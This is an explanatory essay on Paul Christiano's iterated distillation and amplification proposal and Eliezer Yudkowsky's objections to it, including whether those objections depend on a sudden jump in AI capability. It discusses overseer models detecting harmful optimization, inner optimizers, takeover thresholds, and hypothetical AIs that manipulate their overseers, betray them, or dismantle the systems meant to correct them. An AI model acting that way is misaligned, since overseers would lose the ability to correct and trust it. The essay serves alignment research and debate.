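# MIRI's objections to capability amplification and whether they depend on a sudden jump in AI ability

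## How amplification works and what "continuous" can mean

Capability amplification is a proposal for building AI systems that are far more capable than people and still try to do what people want. Paul Christiano set it out in October 2016. He later led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, then moved to the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. In his work, a system is "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operators want, however well or badly it does so.

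Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the fullest set of objections to amplification. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from causing catastrophe. He and Christiano disagree about whether amplification would work and about whether AI will improve smoothly or in a sudden jump. To tell whether the first disagreement depends on the second, we need to know how amplification works and what "smoothly" means, because people in this debate use the word for several different things.

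### The loop

Developers usually train an AI system against a score. A game of Go has one, but nobody can write down a score for "be a good personal assistant". If developers reward results they like, the system may learn to produce those results by methods they would hate. If they train it to copy a human expert, its behavior and ability both stay within a familiar range.

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano tried to avoid this choice by asking for a procedure that turns a policy into a better one, instead of trying to define a good policy. A policy is any rule that maps inputs to outputs. He allowed the procedure to be slow and use a lot of resources.

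In his example, a person has twenty seconds and a weak question-answering assistant to work out whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The assistant does not know, so the person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. This is amplification, because the person and the assistant together answered a question that the assistant could not answer alone.

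A slightly harder question shows why the procedure has to repeat. Suppose somebody wants to rank salt, sugar and baking soda by solubility, and has time for three calls to the assistant in twenty seconds. In the first round, the person can't rank them, because comparing two substances takes all three calls. But the person can make many such comparisons, one at a time, and developers can then train a new model to give the same answers without the intermediate steps. Christiano's followers call this distillation. In the second round, the person works with the new model, which can compare any two common substances in a single call. The person uses the three calls to compare salt with sugar, salt with baking soda, and sugar with baking soda, which gives the ranking. Developers distill again, and the third model ranks substances in one step.

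Write A(n) for the model after n rounds. Then

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(A(n))).

The procedure is called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Amplify means the person plus many calls to the current model. Christiano assumed a day of human time and a model that takes one second to run, which allows tens of thousands of calls. Distill means whatever training produces a fast model with the same behavior as that combination.

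Each round of the loop produces a model that imitates a larger group of people. Suppose the starting model is useless and the person consults two copies of the current model in each round. A(1) then imitates one person working alone, A(2) imitates three people, and A(n) imitates 2ⁿ − 1. The group never has to be assembled, because each distilled model stands in for everyone below it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented the method as a way to specify goals "beyond human scale" by showing a system how to break tasks up. OpenAI had then tried it only on toy algorithmic problems.

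Christiano defined two terms for discussing how far such a loop can improve a policy. A policy C is *reachable* from A if the amplified version of A is at least as good as C, or if a chain of intermediate policies leads from one to the other. An *obstruction* is a division of all policies into a lower and an upper group such that no amplification of a lower policy is as good as an upper one. His example of a possible obstruction was a group of workers who have never studied calculus, work for one day each, and must produce a good textbook on general relativity. No single worker can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread over many of them, yet together they must describe the physics correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard and did not claim to have solved it.

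### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Christiano took it as a working example of his loop. As he explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the program learns two functions of the board position. The function p predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and v predicts who will win.

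The program chooses each move by running 1,600 steps of tree search, exploring possible continuations and using p and v to decide which are worth following. The search picks a better move than p would alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the outcome of the search directly, so the next search starts from better guesses and goes further. Tree search corresponds to amplification, and training p corresponds to distillation. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, also from October 2017, Yudkowsky likewise described the program's training as capability amplification in Christiano's style.

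Christiano named the main limit of the comparison. Tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, because a hard search for the best way to reach a slightly wrong goal tends to find something bad. He hoped that letting an aligned policy "think longer" would be safer. Readers of his post pointed out another difference. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even when both players are terrible, so the program regularly learns whether it is improving, while a person splitting up questions gets no such feedback. Yudkowsky later based an objection on that difference, arguing that the exact rule for winning is what keeps AlphaGo Zero on its goal.

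### What the scheme needs

Christiano says that the loop needs an amplification step that preserves alignment, meaning that if the assistant is aligned, the person and all the copies together must be aligned too. He also assumes that some people could solve any problem an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given enough assistants, memory and time. If this assumption is wrong, the loop may stay safe but will stop producing more capable assistants.

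A trained model never copies its teacher perfectly, so distillation also requires someone to judge the model's actions, but an action can look fine while causing harm as a side effect. Christiano proposes *informed oversight*. The amplified system, which is more capable than the model in training, judges the model's actions using some information about how the model chose them. One way to provide that information is to train a second model that shares internal weights with the first and writes explanations.

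The remaining requirement is *reliability*, meaning that the trained model never fails catastrophically, even on an input it meets once in a billion times. Christiano suggested that developers could search for inputs that make the model misbehave, prove mathematically that it will not, or learn to read its internal workings well enough to predict misbehavior. He called informed oversight and reliability hard problems, and told Yudkowsky in 2018 that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

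These precautions must also add little overhead, or developers who skip them will pull ahead. Christiano gave an example in which he would be happy with a total overhead of 20 percent. Extra training adds 10 percent. The overseer costs a thousand times as much to run as the model but steps in only once in ten thousand runs, which adds the other 10 percent. In the same 2017 text, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for one important class of AI systems at "perhaps as high as 50%".

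### Three things that can be continuous, or not

Informed oversight works only while the overseer is more capable than the model it judges. If one round of training produced a model far more capable than its overseer, oversight would fail. The scheme therefore depends on *capability continuity*, which means that each new AI system is only slightly more capable than the one before.

Much of the public argument has been about *impact continuity*, which is whether AI's effect on the world, such as on economic growth, passes through intermediate levels before it becomes extreme. Much of the fear concerns the *takeover threshold*, the point at which an AI could seize control if it tried, leaving nobody able to correct a failure.

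AI capability can rise smoothly while its impact arrives suddenly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI's contribution grows steadily from almost nothing. Engineers see this steady growth, but everyone else sees very little until shortly before AI dominates the economy.

Impact can also rise smoothly after a jump in capability. Suppose a laboratory finds a new training method, and its next model can do the work of a first-rate engineer when the previous one could only do the work of a clerk. If the chips to run it are scarce and factories take years to build, the economy may still speed up gradually.

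AI can cross the takeover threshold even when capability and impact both grow smoothly. If every model is 2 percent more capable than its predecessor, one of them will still be the first that could overpower its operators, and graphs of capability and impact might not show which one. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes a related point, using historical cases to suggest that a gradual transition could still leave one party in a commanding position. That party might be a government or a company, so this falls short of a takeover by an AI. Conversely, a sudden leap in drug design could save millions of lives and raise growth sharply without giving any AI the means to seize power.

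### The world-output test

*Takeoff* usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would be slow, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one, and the worse version will already transform the world. To make the claim testable, he defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

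A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. At a more familiar 3 percent, a doubling takes about 23 years. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any economy would pass, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over any four-year period that includes that year.

"Slow" is a confusing label for this. The research group AI Impacts compares the test with the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate under Bostrom's definitions. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labor obsolete. He thought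 Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap would be about a month.

The test measures impact, and smooth progress can fail it. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the arithmetic for a simple case in which AI can perfectly replace human workers. Human output starts at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the small difference, so takeoff counts as slow.

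If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, just as steadily, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. Over the four years before that, total output grew by only about 12 percent, so takeoff counts as fast even though the curve has no kink. In this model, the classification depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year, and it can't be used to tell whether any single AI system was much more capable than the one before it.

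Other measures are more directly about capability. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year and 50 percent that it takes less than three, assuming that such AI arrives by 2100. If only tasks in AI research and development are counted, the chance of less than three years falls to about 30 percent. Both estimates reflect the same view of the technology and differ only in where the measured period starts and ends.

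### Chronology

- 2017: Christiano and Yudkowsky debate on Facebook. In October both also write about AlphaGo Zero.
- 24 February 2018: Christiano publishes "Takeoff speeds".
- March to May 2018: Yudkowsky writes down his objections to capability amplification on 16 March. They appear in May, with Christiano's replies inserted.
- September 2021: Christiano and Yudkowsky begin a long argument about takeoff on a Discord server. Soares and other researchers join the wider series of conversations.
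- 2022: The series ends in February with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Rohin Shah, and *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) opens the floor to questions. Later in the year Christiano sets out where he agrees and disagrees with Yudkowsky.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the replies, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, draws largely on arguments that Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already made.

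## Christiano's case that alignment can be kept through small steps

A proof by induction establishes a property for the first item in a series, then shows that whenever one item has the property, the next one has it too. Christiano's argument has this form. The series is the models A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. The property is that no part of the model does harmful optimization, meaning a search for ways to bring about something its overseers would reject. Write S(n) for "A(n) does no harmful optimization". Christiano needs two things:

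- **Base case:** S(0) is true. The first model is a subhuman AI, similar in kind to those that already exist.
- **Step:** if S(n) is true, so is S(n+1). A person and many copies of A(n) form an overseer slightly more capable than the model in training, and the overseer uses that advantage to keep harmful optimization out of A(n+1).

S is a modest property. A model can have it and still be incompetent. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2018 that imperfect imitations would "mess up all over the place", and that he wanted a setup in which being much dumber does not break alignment. In his view misalignment has specific causes, namely optimization pressures inside the system. If developers start with parts that are free of them, and combine the parts without adding any, the result should be free of them too. (Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole.)

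Christiano also does not assume that good behavior learned in one situation will carry over to another. Each round of his scheme trains a new model under a new overseer, on the inputs the system is producing at that point. Yudkowsky had asked whether corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its overseers stay in control, would survive as the AI grew smarter. Christiano answered that he had not seriously considered relying on that in more than four years. He cared about whether developers could combine agents without introducing new harmful optimization, and about how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input.

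An induction needs a property that is definitely true or false of each model. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. If so, the induction cannot begin, however small the steps. S is more specific than "aligned", but someone still has to decide which optimization is harmful. Christiano conceded that the line between harmful and harmless optimization can blur. If an AI guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the best way to satisfy that guess, an innocent error becomes a search directed against that person. He hoped that aiming for corrigible behavior rather than the best possible behavior would make the line sharper, but he called this hope highly speculative.

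### The 2017 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the induction on Facebook in 2017. Yudkowsky began with what he called an oversimplified straw version of their disagreement. In this version, Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning performs more and more faithfully, and he looks for a way to combine many such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky, in turn, thinks whatever grows inside the trained model will kill its builders once the model is large enough.

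Yudkowsky's example was natural selection, which optimized genes and accidentally produced humans, who are optimizers themselves. He argued that a training process that can predict complicated human judgments must be choosing among hypotheses as large as a human mind, so the process that grows inside the model will be as intelligent as a human. He called this an unavoidable chicken-and-egg problem. Christiano might try training a million such models and making them compete to give the best predictions. Yudkowsky expected that to need exponentially many samples in theory. He expected it to fail in practice because anyone trying to control hostile superintelligences has already lost, and the system would kill Christiano before he completed one basic operation.

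Christiano called the sketch mostly correct and agreed that an arbitrarily large black box would be fatal to the humans who dealt with it. But he said that before anybody tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent trains a network through many small adjustments to its weights, so he thought intelligence would "almost necessarily increase continuously". Developers would therefore maintain alignment from one system to the next instead of suddenly adding it to a very powerful one. The gap between the smartest aligned AI they had and the AI they were training would always be small. He added that this did not make the problem easy.

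Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who later led Redwood Research, then guessed at Yudkowsky's reply, which was that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but nobody was likely to have one. He thought Yudkowsky would also argue that even a dumb aligned AI would have to come from a learner powerful enough to produce unaligned optimizers inside itself. And a long chain of imitations would be slow and expensive, so without an unlikely amount of coordination, somebody would skip it and build the IQ 200 system directly.

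Christiano replied that the first step used an AI like those of 2017. He argued that anyone who thought this step impossible should therefore be willing to name a system of that time that could not be aligned or could not take part in amplification. He also cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that such a loop could work. In his view, the worst dangers were inner optimizers (called "daemons" in the thread) and the possibility that no form of amplification preserves alignment.

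Shlegeris answered the challenge on Yudkowsky's behalf, suggesting that existing networks could not help much without attention, memory and hierarchical planning, and that adding those features would introduce the inner optimizers. Christiano thought breaking a question into pieces was a relatively easy kind of amplification that could probably work with existing models, though he considered tree search like AlphaGo Zero's much easier to get working.

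Developers have since built large language models around attention, and these models can clearly help a person split up a question, so Christiano was right that useful first steps were close. Neither their usefulness nor the example of AlphaGo Zero settles whether they satisfy S. AlphaGo Zero shows that a chain of imitations can greatly increase ability, but the rules of Go defined winning at every stage.

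### Which premises need small steps

The argument uses capability continuity only to support the claim that the model in training is never far ahead of its overseer. The induction also requires amplification that adds no harmful optimization, informed oversight that catches harmful optimization, reliability, and low overhead. The starting model must be free of harmful optimization yet useful enough to begin the chain.

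Any of these could be missing even if AI improves perfectly smoothly. Neither of the points Shlegeris made on Yudkowsky's behalf depends on a sudden jump, since one concerns the start of the chain and the other concerns the resources it requires.

Christiano's remark about gradient descent concerns a single training run, which is a different claim from saying that successive products will be similar in ability. If ability rises smoothly during a run, a laboratory can stop partway, build an overseer from the partly trained model and then continue. A laboratory that trains for three months without checking the model has chosen to take one large step, even if ability rose smoothly.

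Calendar time matters less to the argument. The same number of small steps could fit into the one to five years Christiano suggested to Filan or the month he attributed to Yudkowsky, though a month would leave people little time to fix a step that went wrong.

Yudkowsky objected to the base case again in 2018. He wrote that a person with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years. He argued that the first AI able to build better aligned AIs must already be very smart and dangerous, and that gradient descent is too crude to align it. Christiano answered that he was nearly always discussing systems in which gradient descent does the optimizing and the AI helps oversee it. He expected AIs to take over the optimizing only in the very long run. Later proposals give AIs more of the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes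 a strategy in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing their aligned successors.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the inductive form of the argument. People who want an airplane learn aerodynamics rather than building birds, joining them into platforms and joining those into larger platforms. Nor would voters get honest government by electing representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who then elect others slightly smarter again, and so on. In his view, people who know how to do a thing can do it directly, and recursion cannot make up for not knowing how.

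Christiano accepted a good part of this. He said that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without the repeated training, but only with an enormous amount of computation. AlphaGo Zero likewise needed a search method that would play perfect Go with unlimited computation, and the training only reduced the computation to a practical amount. He took this as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was over two questions, neither of which concerns how fast AI improves. His best guess was that half of it was about the difficulty of amplification and half was about whether anything like gradient descent could give a guarantee about a model's worst behavior.

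### Why the work might keep up

Even if every step is possible, each might need months of new research, and competitors would not wait. Yudkowsky expected something like this, predicting "Project Chaos and Software Despair" for anybody using gradient descent to reproduce human-level thought within limits drawn from human-labeled examples. He compared this to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. He wrote that GANs would have worked more or less the first time if Christiano were right about how the world works.

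Christiano replied that GANs had. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said he had them running the night he thought of them. Christiano would be content if alignment went about as well as GANs had. He did not expect his methods to work on the first attempt, and planned to test them on many small systems whose failure would do no lasting harm. He wanted extending alignment methods to keep taking much less effort than scaling up AI, and the two to happen in parallel.

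He compared this to writing a cryptography library that accepts any security parameter, such as the length of a key. Getting the library to work takes time, and the first few attempts to scale it up expose mistakes. After that, as computers get faster, users run the same algorithms with larger parameters and their messages stay private. Christiano described Yudkowsky as believing that stronger eavesdroppers would always require a lot of extra work.

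Christiano thought there was more than a 1/3 chance that alignment belongs to the class of tasks that scale well, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 percent confident that it does not. But he did not think their larger disagreement depended on this question. He gave substantial weight to a future in which alignment needs constant improvised work, and said that even if he were certain of this, he would still be far from MIRI's public position.

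Cryptography has an advantage that alignment may lack. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries every key, and adds almost none for the user. Nobody has shown that a little more oversight makes harmful optimization so much harder to hide. If eavesdroppers' computers became a thousand times faster overnight, about ten more bits would restore the old margin against that kind of attack. Developers using amplification can't adjust to a sudden jump this way, because they can only build the next overseer out of a model they already have, so a method that works through many small steps could still fail at a large one.

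### A wide margin around catastrophe

Yudkowsky doubted that training would ever give developers exactly what they trained for. He expected a model that mostly fits the target but has "squiggles", odd regions where an unusual input produces behavior nobody intended. Image classifiers already had them, since some pictures that look normal to a person fool the network. He argued that a powerful system would keep reaching these regions because it searches for unusual plans, and that more computing power would not remove them.

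Christiano answered that he did not need an exact fit. If a model does badly on new inputs, developers can train it on those inputs and carry on. This fails only when they cannot recover from a mistake, for example because the model used it to dismantle the system that would have corrected it. He therefore asked only that models reliably avoid catastrophic failures, meaning those that nobody could recover from even if they happened in the laboratory. Developers could leave a very wide margin around such actions and let the model be conservative about anything irreversible.

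For this approach to work, leaving the margin must not make the intended task much harder for the model, and training must be able to distinguish a model that leaves a wide margin from one that would fail catastrophically in some case. Christiano thought the margin might be an "easy" property, meaning that a great many possible models satisfy it, so training could search among them for a capable one.

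Testing alone is unlikely to achieve this. Christiano asked readers to suppose that finding the Nth way a model can fail takes 2ᴺ seconds. A thousand times as much testing would then find only about ten more failures, and the model would receive far more inputs in deployment than in testing.

Christiano was more hopeful about failures in which a model uses its intelligence against its overseers. He argued that gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. Any part that could produce an intelligent betrayal must therefore also be active on the training data, where overseers could in principle detect it. He warned that this reasoning was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

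One commenter objected that large tasks leave no room for a margin. If people use an AI to help prevent nuclear war, all of its reasoning involves avoiding catastrophe. People could split the work into small decisions and take votes, which protects against independent errors, but a mistaken picture of the world produces many errors in the same direction. This seriously limits how much protection a margin can give. Christiano aimed only to exclude failures that he regarded as failures of alignment. An honest misjudgment about nuclear strategy would not be one of these, though it could still kill a great many people.

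### The missing guarantee

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered at least $10,000 for good arguments against his scheme. A commenter in the 2018 discussion found a gap in the inductive step.

The induction relied on guarantees that the overseer, Amplify(A), performs well on average and does no harmful optimization of its own. For both to hold for the next model, Distill(Amplify(A)), the overseer has to notice and reject any harmful optimization that distillation may introduce. Good average performance does not ensure this, because the overseer could do well on nearly everything and still miss one obscure kind of harmful optimization. Its own good behavior does not ensure it either, because an overseer that does nothing harmful may still be bad at detecting harmful optimization in another model. The commenter concluded that the argument needed a third guarantee, that the overseer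 can detect any harmful optimization in its successors. The successors would need the same ability, or the induction would fail one round later.

Christiano replied that detection was itself a task, roughly "find an input on which the new model behaves malignly", and that performing well on average at this task was enough. The commenter objected that an overseer could detect the problem in every possible successor except the one it actually had. Christiano answered that he was not averaging over possible successors. About half of the overseer's work would be checking the current model repeatedly during training, so an overseer that failed on the current model would be failing on average.

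Christiano meant repeated testing to turn average performance into a guarantee about the worst case. If the overseer fails 10 percent of the time, he said, 10 percent of the tests fail, which is different from the model failing on 10 percent of its inputs. If the tests are independent, six in a row would miss a given flaw about once in a million times. Developers could also freeze a model that seemed safe and test it for much longer.

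The commenter doubted that the tests would behave so conveniently. Christiano was relying on a type of result from learning theory which, for any sequence of tasks, has the form

average performance of A > average performance of M − a small constant,

where M is any model in some comparison class. Such a bound allows a thousand wrong answers in a row. Christiano agreed, and said that developers would then run the check 1,001 times, probably still a tiny fraction of the training. That works if the run of errors ends. If the overseer has a blind spot that training never corrects, it will miss the same flaw every time.

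The bound also helps only if some model M in the class is good at the checking. Christiano called a task "not too hard" if some model in the class could do it well, and he saw the whole problem of reliability as setting up the checking to meet that condition. If no trainable model could certify that another was safe, he said, "we are just screwed anyway". His answer replaces the third guarantee with an assumption that detection is learnable. Small steps make this assumption more plausible, because they keep the overseer ahead of the model it inspects, but they do not prove it.

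The commenter also argued that the world changes after deployment, so a model may need new training from an overseer that still includes a person. People may be far too slow to oversee AIs that think much faster. Developers would then have to wait and fall behind, or go on without enough human feedback to be safe. Christiano hoped to reduce the person's part to answering very small questions, or to remove the person. He put the chance of that at 50 percent or more, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

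## Yudkowsky's objection that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

Christiano's induction needs a way to combine aligned assistants into an aligned group. Yudkowsky did not see how any combination could do this, and he explained why in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the scheme. More generally, he complained that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another worse, so he could find no version of the scheme that met them all. Christiano accepted the difficulties as legitimate but did not see why Yudkowsky expected them to be so hard.

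Yudkowsky began by arguing that a system made of aligned parts can still behave badly, which he thought Christiano would grant. Concluding that the whole is aligned therefore requires a further assumption. He illustrated this with a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind.

### Searle's room, turned round

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, shut in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out answers, and they conclude that somebody in the room speaks Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Searle's conclusion that a programmed computer may appear to understand a language without understanding it. Many critics replied that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper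 could understand Chinese even though he does not.

Yudkowsky sides with the critics. If the room can understand Chinese while the man inside does not, a property of the parts need not be a property of the whole. He then applies this to the man's wishes. If the room is ordering dinner, a man who hates fish can't tell which characters mean fish, so his taste doesn't affect the order. His morals don't affect what the room writes either, so a kind man could copy out the instructions for a murder without knowing it.

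This use of the example does not depend on whether Searle is right that the room only simulates understanding. Either way, the room sends out an order, and the man has no say in what the order contains.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Searle's room holds one person, whereas amplification would use an enormous number. A 1961 short story by Anatoly Dneprov, which the encyclopedia article *Chinese room* describes, is a closer match for amplification. In it, a stadium full of people act as switches and memory cells and together translate a sentence of Portuguese, a language none of them knows.

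Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to say what the group of assistants would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around other workers' phone numbers, without any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps fair.

The phone numbers correspond to the pointers to other workers that workers can send each other in the schemes from *Capability amplification*. By sending pointers, one worker can pass on far more information than anyone could read in a day. In the most general version, the workers also share an external memory and can run any program on it. This makes the group very flexible, but it also lets the workers run a program that none of them understands.

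The one-day limit comes from training. The model learns from examples of people at work, and developers could not collect enough examples if each one took a month. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He was much less hopeful about the version he considered realistic, in which the first workers would be less intelligent than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

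In his view, an agent's alignment applies to what the agent understands. A worker who sees that a plan would hurt somebody can refuse to pass it on. If no worker can see which actions lead to which consequences, none has grounds to refuse, and Yudkowsky saw no other obvious way for the workers' good intentions to affect what the group does.

### Inventing an algorithm in one-day shifts

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a group could not do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. A good adjustment to a network's weights takes account of how the slope of the error changes as the weights change, but recording this fully requires a table, the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. As *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) explains, the Hessian-free method works without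 building the table. It calculates the table's effect on one direction at a time, for example by comparing slopes at two nearby points, and uses a series of these results to choose an adjustment.

Hessian-free optimization was already out of fashion, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. *Meta-Learning with Hessian-Free Approach in Deep Neural Nets Training* (2018) attributes this to the amount of computation, since each training step needs roughly 10 to 100 inner calculations. Yudkowsky picked it because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no similar metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. He thought it even less likely that such a person would come up with one.

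The workers in his example are bright but know only arithmetic when they start. By the end of the day they can understand algebra, and then their time is up. Yudkowsky asked how any number of them could arrive at Hessian-free optimization, unless they were merely operating a Turing machine that ran a much smarter AI. (A Turing machine is a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing one symbol at a time.)

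This leaves Christiano with a dilemma. If some worker is to understand the invention, that worker has to start from arithmetic and learn calculus and then numerical optimization in a day, which seems infeasible. If no worker understands it, the group is only executing an algorithm, and its members' alignment does not carry over to the result. Yudkowsky considered letting the workers depart from the rules on grounds of conscience, but he thought this would not help, because people who do not understand Hessian-free optimization can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

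Christiano had set himself a very similar problem in 2016, in which one-day workers must write a textbook on general relativity. *Capability amplification* identifies concepts slightly too complicated for any one worker as the most interesting obstacle, and adds that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly do not address it. Both men knew the task was hard, but Yudkowsky added that a group that succeeded might be dangerous, because it would have an ability that none of its members could supervise.

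### Christiano's narrower condition

Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned." His induction instead assumed that combining the parts adds no harmful optimization. Yudkowsky had said he wanted a narrower assumption that was true, and Christiano proposed this one.

The Turing machine example refutes the general rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole, but it does not refute Christiano's condition. The danger depends largely on where the program came from, which the example does not specify. Workers might write the program in small pieces, each with a purpose that its author understands. Or they might try millions of programs and keep whichever performs best, in which case nobody would know what else that program was optimizing for.

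In Yudkowsky's example of a bad case, the group as a whole amounts to a search for whatever output its members approve of most strongly. He expected a search much smarter than the members to find ways of manipulating them, because people with an IQ of 90 who have one day to think are not hard to fool. Christiano "definitely" agreed that aligned workers can carry out misaligned optimization. He thought they really disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning whether hard thinking can be divided among limited workers at all.

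A hostile commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objected that even ordinary people are under pressure to be misaligned, since those who act on another's behalf often serve themselves. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove such pressure but had not claimed to have done so. He also listed ways it could come back. The workers might deliberately run powerful optimization to stay competitive, and be unable to align it. Some ideas might spread through the group simply because they are good at spreading. A worker might also start to pursue a harmful goal, at random or in response to an unusual situation. He thought there were plausible approaches to all of these problems, but said he was still struggling with them.

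So the condition may well be sufficient, but nobody had shown how to meet it while also making the group much smarter. Another commenter doubted that the condition made the problem any easier. If every worker faithfully does a small assigned job, it hardly matters whether the workers are aligned, and safety depends on the method for fitting the jobs together. Finding a safe method could then be as hard as aligning an AI. This seems right for a group that mechanically follows a fixed procedure, but less clearly so for one whose members choose which questions to ask, because each member then brings some judgment to the design.

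A third reader compared the group with a company, which can achieve things that no single employee could and is usually only moderately misaligned. The reader thought this was because the executives have a rough view of the whole, and suggested that a hierarchy of assistants could work the same way. But Christiano's workers have only a day to form the kind of view that executives have years to build up.

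### Go with and without a winner

Yudkowsky also thought that AlphaGo Zero was a misleading model for amplification, because the rules of Go provide a measure of success that doesn't depend on the program's own evaluations.

For contrast, he imagined a Go-playing network that feeds its internal state back into itself and picks somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 iterations. They then start the first network from that state, run it for another 200 iterations, and train on the result. If the original network improves only up to a point, however long it runs, it will then settle on one move as best or drift among several. The procedure includes no outside score to show whether those choices are any good, so it may not produce the better and better players that somebody might expect, or ones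 that still play to win.

Amplification resembles this network because its developers have to rely on what the group concludes after more thought. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is also what makes it attractive, because if a system isn't optimized for an outside score, nothing pushes it away from its members' values. But such a system can become very smart only if the thing being amplified would already become very smart given unlimited time.

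*Capability amplification* describes this limit more exactly. Write H for a person working for one day with ordinary tools, and ∅ for a policy that does nothing. Amplifying ∅ gives ∅⁺, a procedure that calls only on H. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls on H and ∅⁺, and since ∅⁺ consists of calls to H, so does ∅⁺⁺. The sequence continues:

∅, ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺, ∅⁺⁺⁺, … → Ω

Under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification approaches a fixed point Ω, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged. If Ω can't do a task, additional rounds will not help. Yudkowsky's question about the Go network then becomes whether Ω is highly intelligent or only modestly capable.

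Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person has only a short time. In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* he granted that the Go program is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. The history of science gives some support to his expectation of convergence, since people with limited lives have built up knowledge that no individual holds. But scientists had decades each, and they could often settle a disagreement with an experiment.

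### How short a shift can be

The commenters on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* tried to work out where division of labor would turn into blind rule-following. One of them thought that figuring out how to scan a human brain and run it as software would take a good scientist at least a year of reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could really not match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could match the one scientist and do so safely.

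The commenter was more doubtful about ten-minute shifts. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each together have about ten thousand times as much thinking time as one scientist has in a week, but the commenter thought they could not match that one scientist unless they became "human transistors". In a week, a newcomer can spend a day or two learning what earlier workers found out and the rest adding to it. Ten minutes is too short for this, so the knowledge has to exist in the arrangement of the workers instead of in anybody's head. The group would then be running a kind of virtual machine, and the commenter did not trust thinking that happened there.

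Christiano answered that workers can divide up the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory holds that reality is the only object that satisfies constraints A and B, one worker can handle A and another B, and neither has to hold the whole theory. He claimed that anything people can write down formally can be divided this way. Intuition is then mainly a faster way to reach what the formal steps would also reach, and amplification doesn't need to be fast. On this view, calculus and Hessian-free optimization are not especially hard cases.

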